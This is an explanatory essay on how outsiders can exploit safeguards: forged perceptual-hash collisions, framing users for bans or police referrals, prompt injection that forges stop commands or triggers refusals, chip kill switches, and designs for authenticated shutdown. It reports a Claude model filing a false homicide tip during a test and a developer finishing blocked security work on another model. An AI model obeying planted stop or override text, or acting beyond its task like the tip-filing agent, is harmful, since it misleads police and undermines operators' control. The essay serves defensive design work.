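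Microsoft replied that it had reduced the risk and that customers could turn off automatic actions or have Defender quarantine files. Quarantine is better than deletion because an administrator can restore the file, but a website still stops working while its database is in quarantine. Kaspersky said the problem wasn't a security vulnerability, though it planned improvements. SafeBreach demonstrated all these attacks itself and doesn't report any criminal use of them.

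### How a perceptual hash works

Platforms that search for images of child sexual abuse face a similar problem with much higher stakes. They check uploaded pictures against a database of hashes, short codes computed from known illegal images, so they don't need the images themselves. A perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same after small edits such as resizing or compression, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

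In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photographs on their way to iCloud, its online storage service, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

1. Software resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A neural network turns the picture into *z*, a list of 128 numbers representing its visual features.
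3. The software compares *z* with 96 fixed boundaries and writes one bit for each:

*hᵢ* = 1 if *bᵢ* · *z* > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here *bᵢ* is a list of 128 numbers that defines boundary *i*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the total shows which side of the boundary the picture is on. A small edit hardly changes *z*, so most or all of the 96 bits stay the same. Two unrelated pictures usually fall on different sides of many boundaries. If they fall on the same side of all 96, they have the same hash, which is called a collision.

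### Forced collisions

Accidental collisions are rare. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photographs with the real database and found three false matches. Dwyer (2021) found some collisions in a large public collection of pictures (*ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*). A more recent test in *Double Down on Defense* (2026) found none for NeuralHash.

Deliberate collisions are much easier to produce. A developer extracted NeuralHash from Apple's phone software and posted a working copy. Within hours, researchers had made two completely different images with the same hash, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*.

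Struppek and colleagues then measured how often this works. They built a stand-in database of hashes from 20,580 pictures of dogs and took 10,000 unrelated pictures. For each picture, a program chose the closest hash in the database and adjusted the pixels to make the picture's own hash match it, with a penalty for visible changes. It succeeded with 90.8% of the pictures, after an average of 1,190 adjustments. Many of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, some conspicuous and others hardly noticeable.

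The program could choose among thousands of target hashes. An attacker who knew only a few real hashes would presumably find the task harder, which is why Apple kept its database encrypted. But Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who knows of an illegal image in the database can compute its hash.

An attacker might also alter an image before it enters the database so that its hash matches a victim's harmless photograph, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes. The system would then flag the victim's photograph, even though it was never altered. The attacker would first have to get the altered image into the database, which access controls and logging make harder.

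### Apple's reply

Apple told journalists that the extracted version of NeuralHash was not the final one, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported. Apple's servers also could not read any matches until an account had more than a threshold number, initially 30. Apple would then check the matching pictures with a second, secret hash, and human reviewers would look at low-resolution copies before Apple disabled the account or reported anyone.

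Apple chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion, even if NeuralHash wrongly matched one harmless picture in a million. For an account with a million photographs, that error rate would produce one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is

*P*(30 or more) ≈ *e*⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³

which is far below Apple's limit. Forged matches aren't independent, though. An attacker who can make one can make 30, and at the success rate Struppek and colleagues measured, this would take about 33 attempts. The threshold is excellent protection against bad luck but only adds some work for an attacker, who must also get all those pictures into the victim's iCloud library.

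The second hash and the reviewers are better protection against forgery. Dwyer ran the two colliding images through CLIP, a different image-recognition model, and it easily told them apart. Fooling two systems with one picture is much harder, especially if one of them is secret. A forged picture that got past both would still look harmless to a reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by 9to5Mac, concluded that attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) takes that possibility more seriously and suggests that protesters could overwhelm the system with false alarms.

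Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism, much of it about privacy, and abandoned it in December 2022 without launching it.

### Planting a genuine image

A much simpler attack, which *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) calls "image seeding", gets past all of Apple's checks. The attacker sends a real illegal image to the person or community they want to harm. The hash correctly matches, a second hash confirms the match, and a reviewer sees an illegal image. Apple's document states that its reviewers would be "confirming one thing only", that the pictures showed abuse. They weren't supposed to work out who had put them there.

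An attacker who has an illegal image to take a hash from could plant that image instead of forging a collision, a harmless-looking picture with a matching hash. A victim might willingly save the forged picture, whereas most people would delete or report an illegal one. But a reviewer can see that the forged picture is harmless, so human review is a strong defence against forged matches, though a weak one against planted illegal images.

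*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* describes the checks that usually follow an automated match. A moderator at the company examines the image, although a few companies skip this step. In the United States, the report then goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which assesses it separately before forwarding it to the police. The police are the first in this chain whose job includes finding out how the image got into the account, and by then the person framed may have lost the account and become a suspect.

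There is little evidence that attackers have forged matches in practice. The same paper reported in 2022 that there were no known real-world attacks on perceptual-hash systems in more than a decade of widespread use. That finding covers attacks on the hash and is only weak evidence about image seeding, because a seeded image would look like an ordinary correct detection.

### Bans and police referrals by AI companies

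AI companies now use similar procedures for what people write. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and other tools to flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then review in context. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI tries to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and block new ones, which would stop a person banned by mistake from just opening another account. When a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

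OpenAI has relaxed its criteria for police referrals since June 2025, when it banned the account of a person who later carried out a deadly attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company didn't tell the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer rules, which allow for users who don't mention a target, means or time. The change is easy to defend, since the old rules missed the attacker, but it also means that someone trying to frame a user would have fewer details to invent.

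OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such referrals in six weeks and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for them.

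OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. The police had two months of his chats, and they visited the woman, who had saved many of the threatening messages he had sent her. An attacker who typed threats into somebody else's account would find it much harder to fake evidence outside the chats, such as those messages. But the police would still have to investigate, which could frighten the account's owner for a few weeks.

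### Could someone plant the evidence?

An attacker could take over a user's account and type the forbidden material directly, or plant it in a web page or file that the user's AI assistant will read. Wikipedia editors have already used Anthropic's test string against TomWikiAssist, and its operator found usage-policy violations in the agent's logs even though the text had come from a talk page. Shi and colleagues showed that an altered picture can make an image guardrail flag its user for breaking a particular rule. Neither case shows that such a flag led to a ban or a police report.

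OpenAI's reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which should often reveal that a strange passage came from a web page. Threats typed into a stolen account would be harder to recognise as someone else's, especially if the attacker continued them for weeks. OpenAI's description of its process doesn't mention stolen accounts or planted text.

The reviewers may also have too little time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Flooding that team with false alarms could delay its review of both real warnings and innocent users' cases.

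A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals. But in its usage policy it promises only that users "may have the ability to appeal", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. The clause gives no deadline for a reply and doesn't explain how OpenAI decides. Someone framed through a stolen account would have to show that another person typed the messages, and OpenAI holds most of the login records that could prove it.

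The evidence therefore suggests that parts of this attack could work, but in the police cases described here, the accused apparently wrote the threats themselves. None is a documented case of a stranger deliberately getting an AI user banned or reported. Outsiders would struggle to spot such a case, because companies rarely publish the conversations behind their decisions.

### The Philadelphia tip

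An AI system has already sent the police false information without an attacker's help. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

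Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam. But Anthropic didn't tell them about it until more than 11 weeks after the test, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). People have always been able to send false tips, and a public form has to accept information from strangers to be useful. An AI agent could send far more of them, each worded differently, which would make them harder to filter out as spam.

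## Who else could use a shutdown switch?

A shutdown switch acts before anyone has judged whether the command is genuine, whereas the Philadelphia police could mark a false tip as spam. People need the switch when a system is misbehaving and must be stopped quickly, so it has to be quick to reach and hard for the system to resist. An outsider who reaches it can stop a system that is working properly. Operators can add checks to keep outsiders away, but each check delays the shutdown in a real emergency.

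A switch's designer has four questions to answer:

1. Who may give the command?
2. How does the system verify that the command came from them?
3. What state does the system enter?
4. Who can restart it?

Anyone near a factory machine may press its red emergency button, and nothing checks who they are. The machine stops, and releasing the button doesn't restart it. This design is sensible because few strangers can get into the building, and a false stop only wastes some work, while somebody may lose a hand if the machine stops too late. The same design would be reckless for a switch that works over the internet.

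### Traffic cones and false pedestrians

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes a car that flashed its lights and stayed where it was. The group, Safe Street Rebel, had done this dozens of times to Waymo and Cruise cars. Mission Local (2023) followed the group on a night when it stopped three cars, and reports that it stopped about ten on its best night that week.

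The activists triggered the safeguard without disabling it. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but Waymo called this explanation incorrect. Neither company answered when NPR asked why cones worked. The cars may simply have detected a stationary obstacle directly ahead.

Anyone with a cone could give this stop command, with no identity check. The car then stayed in the street until someone removed the cone. The activists said that company teams could arrive within ten minutes. Stopping is usually safer than driving on when a car can't interpret its surroundings, but not if the stopped car is blocking an ambulance. The city's transport agency opposed the protest partly for that reason. San Francisco's police and fire departments had already counted 55 cases in six months of driverless cars obstructing rescue operations. The activists tried to avoid cars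 with passengers, but they approached at least one by mistake because its windows were dark.

Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, found a similar weakness in open-source driving software. He told NPR that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious, so ordinary objects could cause abrupt halts. Images can also trigger a stop. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. They also made the car stop in the middle of the road by briefly inserting a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard.

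These attacks also trigger a working safeguard, and they leave less evidence than a cone does. Sudden braking may be more dangerous than a parked robotaxi because another car may be close behind. Developers can't solve the problem by having the car ignore pedestrians it is unsure about, since some of them will be real.

### Triton

The attackers behind the Triton malware wanted to disable the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery but accidentally triggered it. The system is a set of controllers that halt the process when conditions become unsafe. The malware was meant to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. The FBI (2022) says that it altered the firmware, or built-in software, in the controllers' memory.

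In August 2017, a check on the controllers' code failed during the attack and the system shut down safely, according to the *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). An investigation of the shutdown then uncovered the malware. The security company FireEye, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware*, concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had stopped operations "inadvertently".

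The safeguard worked because it failed closed, which kept the refinery from running with compromised protection. But an attacker who only wants to halt production could exploit this by deliberately corrupting the code, though that takes far more skill and access than using a cone. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), which uses another name for Triton, describes the malware as highly targeted and unlikely to threaten the manufacturer's other customers immediately.

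### Off switches in AI chips

A remote off switch in AI chips could stop computers in many countries at once. American proposals for such controls are mainly meant to stop smuggling. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has little control over a chip once it has been smuggled in. An off switch would make a stolen or smuggled chip worth much less.

Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, wanted regulators to require that chips report their location and that unlicensed chips not start. Foster said much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In January 2024, RAND, a research organisation, had suggested a related design in which a licence lets a chip do a limited amount of processing before the owner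 must renew it.

A chip that runs under a licence stops when the licence expires, so no one has to send a stop command. An attacker therefore has no command to forge, but can try to block renewals. If, for example, licences last 30 days and each chip renews when it has 10 days left, the licensing service can be offline for up to 10 days without stopping any chips. But if the service refuses renewals in an emergency, chips will keep running for another 10 to 30 days. Shorter licences would allow a faster stop, but would also let an attacker cause damage with a shorter outage.

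#### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can bring down a system, but a built-in switch is a single point of failure that the owner can't remove. Nvidia compared such a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. The company accepted software that can find or wipe a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls it.

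Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* notes that China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. But the technical argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. If one key could stop every chip of a given model, stealing it would be worth an enormous effort. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that a shutdown could endanger lives if a hospital or other critical service depended on the chips and had no backup. A flaw in the shutdown mechanism might also remain in old chips long after the law had changed.

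Other parts of the objection are weaker. Nvidia lists scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles among the uses of its chips, but the main bill covers chips for AI data centres. Requiring the user's consent makes sense for disabling a lost phone, but a control meant for smugglers can't depend on their consent. Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from 1993 with built-in access for the American government. Its best-known flaw, published by Matt Blaze of AT&T in 1994, let users evade the government's access but didn't let strangers listen in. Smugglers could likewise bypass a shutdown switch, while honest owners would still risk having their chips shut down by mistake.

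Some of the replies to industry are more about tracking chips than switching them off. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that Nvidia has called software location checks technically feasible and that prototypes already run on its H100 chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account of talks in which company representatives told him they could "of course" do it. This answers the complaint that tracking is untested, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could secure an off switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, addresses that concern more directly, reporting that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches and deferred harsher controls, such as slowing chips down, until after a study.

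#### The bill in late 2026

The *Chip Security Act* has moved away from off switches. The 2025 text, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, asked for a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the study identified suitable mechanisms, the government would have to develop requirements for them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy exaggerated when it wrote that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch, but the text gave some basis for its concern.

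By June 2026, that phrase was gone from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a supporter's summary from March, says an earlier clause ensures that the mechanisms don't affect functionality. Huizenga's wording is weaker because it doesn't forbid a switch and leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact.

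Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, which *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as his first signal of support. The final text had not been released by 4 December, so the clause about kill switches could change. Faisal says the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the committee version, under which the Commerce Department would choose among methods such as inspections and location signals, and would have up to a year to bring in the requirement.

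Outsiders could misuse tracking too. Huizenga's amendment would allow a rule requiring a report to the government when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. Someone might trigger such a report by blocking the signals from a competitor's data centre. The owner would have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism, and a report doesn't switch anything off, so a false alarm should do much less damage than a false shutdown.

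Nvidia has meanwhile introduced tracking of its own. On 30 November, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software, which had been optional for these customers, is not a kill switch.

### Forged stop commands for agents

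An attacker can also use prompt injection to forge a stop command. If an AI agent has learned to stop whenever a message tells it to, anyone who can write something it reads may be able to stop it. For example, an attacker could put a fake urgent order from the operator's safety team on a web page. The developer couldn't disable such a message the way Anthropic disabled its test string.

An agent trained to distrust such messages may ignore a real one. An attacker could encourage this by planting a warning that forged stop orders are circulating. The agent cannot reliably identify the genuine message from the text alone.

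The operator can avoid the problem by stopping the agent from outside the model. The program that runs the agent can end its process, and other systems can cancel the passwords and keys it uses. A website owner who objects to an agent can block its account, as Wikipedia's editors eventually did with TomWikiAssist. This protects the site without giving its owner a switch for the whole agent or interrupting the agent's other work.

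#### Whom should the agent obey?

Corrigibility research studies how to design an AI system that accepts correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) use the term for a system that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", so the creators decide what counts as correction. The paper also calls for a system that does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down.

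The difficulty is that a system pursuing a goal usually achieves less of it once someone turns it off, which gives it a reason to resist. One proposal in the paper changes the system's utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet its goals. In simplified form,

*U* = *U*ₙ if *o* ∉ Press

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if *o* ∈ Press

where *o* is what the system observes after its first action *a*, and Press is the set of observations in which someone has pressed the shutdown button. *U*ₙ rewards the normal task and *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. The correction *f*(*a*) makes the expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the system gains nothing by preventing a press or by causing one. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

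The formula covers whether the system will obey the shutdown button, but it doesn't identify who pressed it. If a forged press produces the same observation as a real one, the system will shut down. A system that is indifferent to the button also has no particular reason to keep strangers away from it. Authentication therefore has to come from a separate mechanism, and a perfectly corrigible agent would need it more than one that resists shutdown, because it would obey a forged press.

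The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and that the system then come to a halt "in a safe state". The Act's article on human oversight doesn't prescribe how to check that a stop command came from one of those people.

### Signed commands

Digital signatures, which can protect a text against forgery, can protect a stop command too:

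1. The operator's device writes a command that names the system and the kind of stop, with the current time and a number it has never used before.
2. The device signs the command with the operator's private key.
3. A control program outside the model checks the signature, the time and the number.
4. If all three are valid, the control program stops the agent without consulting the model.

The time and number prevent an attacker from resending a recorded genuine command after the system restarts. A signature still can't protect against someone who steals the key or an employee who misuses it.

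The check takes a fraction of a second, but the operator may need several minutes to find and unlock the device. If the device is lost or its clock is wrong, the control program may reject a legitimate command while the system is doing harm. A spare key reduces that risk but gives attackers another key to steal.

### Approval by several people

Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful. If *n* people hold keys and each is available with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them can sign is

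*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of having enough keys if *p* is the chance of stealing each one. Suppose that three people hold keys, each has an 80% chance of responding within five minutes, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key. These figures are invented:

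| Signatures needed | Legitimate stop possible within five minutes | Attacker has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring a second signature makes the attacker about twenty times less likely to succeed, but about one emergency stop in ten now comes too late, up from one in 125. The calculation assumes that the keys are independent. If all three people keep theirs in the same password manager, one break-in may be enough. All three could also be asleep during a night-time emergency.

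A compromise is to let one person pause the system for 15 minutes and require a second person's signature to extend the pause. The first stop is then as fast as it would be with a single key, and someone who steals one key can cause only a short interruption, provided the system limits repeated pauses. But if the second person doesn't answer, a dangerous system restarts after 15 minutes. An operator who worries more about that than about a false stop could instead require two people to approve a restart, though a thief could then cause a longer outage.

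### A separate channel

The operator can send stop commands over a connection that the agent doesn't use for its work, such as a management network or a physical power switch. This keeps text on a web page from triggering the switch and a misbehaving agent from intercepting the command. The connection also needs its own login, so that an attacker who steals the operator's ordinary password can't use the switch.

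In an emergency, the operator has to leave the screen where the problem appeared and log in somewhere else. If the switch is physical, somebody may have to travel to it. People also rarely use a separate shutdown channel, so they may not discover until the emergency that a password has expired or a cable has come loose.

Some designs send a regular signal that means "keep running" and stop the system if the signal disappears. This protects against a broken channel, but anyone who can interrupt the connection can also stop the system. Waiting for several missed signals makes accidental stops less likely but slows deliberate ones. If the signal comes every 10 seconds and the system waits for six misses, cutting the signal takes about a minute to stop the system.

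### Stopping in stages

The operator can also reduce the damage from a false stop by making the stop less drastic. An agent might first lose permission to make payments or delete files, then finish or undo its current step, and then shut down. A robotaxi might pull over to the kerb before stopping. The victim of a false command loses some time but is less likely to be left with a half-updated database or a car blocking a fire station.

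During an orderly stop, the system keeps operating through the early stages, which is a disadvantage in a real emergency. An agent that takes two minutes to save its work has two more minutes to do harm, and a faulty robotaxi may be unable to reach the kerb safely. The software that carries out the orderly stop may also be the part that has failed. Operators therefore still need a way to cut everything off at once. They could let one person withdraw the agent's permissions and require two people for the full stop, but if the agent has found a way around its permissions, waiting for the second person delays the full stop when speed matters most.

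## How should a safeguard be designed so that outsiders cannot use it?

A shutdown switch can require a signed command, but most safeguards have to react to unsigned text, pictures and files. Designers can't stop outsiders from supplying this material, but they can limit what happens when it triggers a safeguard.

### Treat a refusal as no verdict

A scanner's software can accept only verdicts in an agreed form, such as "malicious" or "clean", and record any other reply as an unfinished check, so that a forced refusal doesn't pass as a clean result. JFrog recommends sending a file whose check is unfinished to conventional code analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer on which the file can run without doing damage) or a person.

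Anthropic lists three forms of refusal for Claude: a classifier's refusal has its own stop reason, a failed check on the input produces an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A program that looks only for the stop reason would mistake the model's own refusal for a finished analysis. Testing software also needs to distinguish refusals from finished answers. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a classifier's refusal as a separate outcome, along with the policy area that triggered it.

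Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard anything the model wrote before a refusal cut it off. That is sensible for a chatbot, but in JFrog's tests, some of the unfinished analyses had already identified the malicious code. A scanner could treat such a warning as a reason to investigate and ignore any statement that the code is safe, since the model may not have reached the dangerous part.

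### Failing open, failing closed and escalating

The main drawback of this rule is the second check. In a hypothetical example, a scanner examines 10,000 software packages, 100 of them malicious. Planted text makes it refuse to classify 20 of the malicious packages, and it accidentally refuses to classify 99 (1%) of the 9,900 clean ones. It classifies the rest correctly.

| When the scanner refuses | Malicious packages let through | Clean packages blocked | Sent to a second check |
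|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Escalate | Depends on the second check | Depends on the second check | 119 |

At 15 minutes per package, it would take a person about 30 hours to give all 119 packages a second check. The effort is worthwhile because 20 of the 119 (17%) are malicious, compared with 1% of all packages.

An attacker can exploit either choice. If the scanner fails open, the attackers behind the other 80 malicious packages have a reason to copy the planted text, and all 100 could get through. If it fails closed, an attacker can try to get the text into other people's packages, perhaps by offering a small correction to the documentation. If this worked on 300 clean packages, the scanner would block about 399 packages in total. To delay a particular security fix, an attacker would only need to get the text into the package that contains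 it.

If the scanner escalates, the attacker can upload 2,000 harmless packages that contain the text. The queue grows to 2,119 packages, or about 530 hours of work, and less than 1% of the packages are malicious. Limiting each account to five packages in the queue would force the attacker to use 400 accounts, though it would also slow down honest publishers with many packages.

Escalation also only postpones the choice between open and closed, because users either can or can't install a package while it awaits review. A package collection could hold back the new version and leave the previous one available. Most users would hardly notice, but urgent fixes would be delayed.

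### Block the smallest possible part

A single ticket containing Anthropic's test string could end a whole support session. Software that checks each ticket or document separately can remove the one that caused the refusal and repeat the request with the rest. This takes more checks, and an attacker can try to get harmful content past the safeguard by splitting it across documents that each look harmless.

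A model can also withhold only part of an answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier training had taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new training teaches three responses: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, each answer earns

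*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. Take some invented scores. A dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 earns nothing, and a flat refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1. A safe partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it.

When a request's purpose was unclear, GPT-5 answered safely 9 percentage points more often than o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The two models also differ in other ways, so Yuan and colleagues trained a pair that differed only in safety method, one using GPT-5's and the other o3's. Human reviewers rated the pair about equally safe, at 0.90 for GPT-5's method and 0.87 for o3's, but they found the answer from GPT-5's method more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the answer from o3's in 30%. GPT-5's mistakes were also milder. Among unsafe answers to questions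 related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A model trained this way might decline the weapons request in a malware comment and still report on the code below it. The study didn't test this, because it used requests from ChatGPT users rather than files with planted text. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should also refuse altogether when a user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, and an attacker could plant such a statement. Even if the model gave a partial answer, a separate guardrail could erase it.

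#### What followed

Later studies have been less encouraging about partial answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. When models responded to an ambiguous request with general information on the same topic, an AI grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When they turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, the figure was 19%. The models chose the type of answer themselves, so they may have given general answers to the riskier requests. Still, leaving out the detailed steps evidently doesn't make an answer safe.

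Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Only 53% of the ambiguous tasks received safe answers for all five wordings, and 25% received a mix of safe and unsafe answers. An outsider who can add a few words to a prompt may therefore still be able to change how the model responds.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that models that interpret pictures rarely gave partial answers, with the highest rate in the GPT-5 family, at 7.9% on average. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and safe alternatives to refusals without changing when a model refuses. That is more considerate to users, but an analyst would still not get a report on the malware. The training in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) comes closer to what the analyst needs because it teaches a model to accept the legitimate part of a request and decline the rest. The paper illustrates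 this with three hand-picked pairs of examples, all questions from users.

### Check where the trigger came from

Software can label each passage as coming from the operator, the user or an outside source, so that a safeguard doesn't mistake a stranger's words for the user's. A request for weapons instructions in the user's message is a reason to refuse. If the same request appears in a file that the user wants checked, the safeguard should treat it as information about the file and not count it against the user.

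JFrog suggests putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything inside is material to examine. This may help the model but not a guardrail that evaluates the whole input at once, so the guardrail also needs to be told which text is in the block. It still can't ignore that text entirely, because a user could put a harmful request in a file and ask the model to carry it out.

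#### Access for approved users

AI companies also check who is asking. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3, an open model.

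In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for approved security workers to three levels:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

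Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government identity document and most participants to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. It warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three levels of access handle a request to demonstrate a published software flaw. The ordinary model either flags the chat or offers defensive help without the exploit. For approved users, the model writes a working demonstration. At the third level, for specialised work such as penetration testing, the model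 will also try the exploit on a live target.

This makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI therefore requires its most trusted users to use logins that resist phishing, and Anthropic will require them at every level from 15 December.

Approval identifies the person who submits a file but not the stranger who wrote it. The Hades comment contained a request for biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's security programme relaxes the safeguards on cybersecurity, and the company has a separate programme for biology. Attackers can choose the subject of a comment, so one about biology could still stop an approved malware analyst.

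One of the programme's safeguards also blocks far more than it needs to. If an organisation on Claude's developer console exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. An employee who can add users could therefore end every colleague's special access, by mistake or on purpose.

### Cap the cost of each check

Limits on time and text stop planted checklists from keeping a guardrail running indefinitely. When Zhou and colleagues tried a time limit, it showed that such limits also need a sound rule for cases where the guardrail returns no verdict.

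Retries need a limit too. Anthropic can automatically send a refused request to as many as three other models that the developer has named. If an agent and its four helpers each make a request at once, and all four models refuse each one, the five requests become 20 attempts. Anthropic advises developers to set a retry budget for each request, because one turn can produce several refusals.

An attacker can use up the fallback model's capacity, because every attempt to use it counts against the customer's request limit for that model. Once that limit is reached, the customer gets the refusal instead, so a flood of triggers could disable the backup just when the customer needs it. Buying enough spare capacity to handle a flood means paying for capacity that goes unused on ordinary days.

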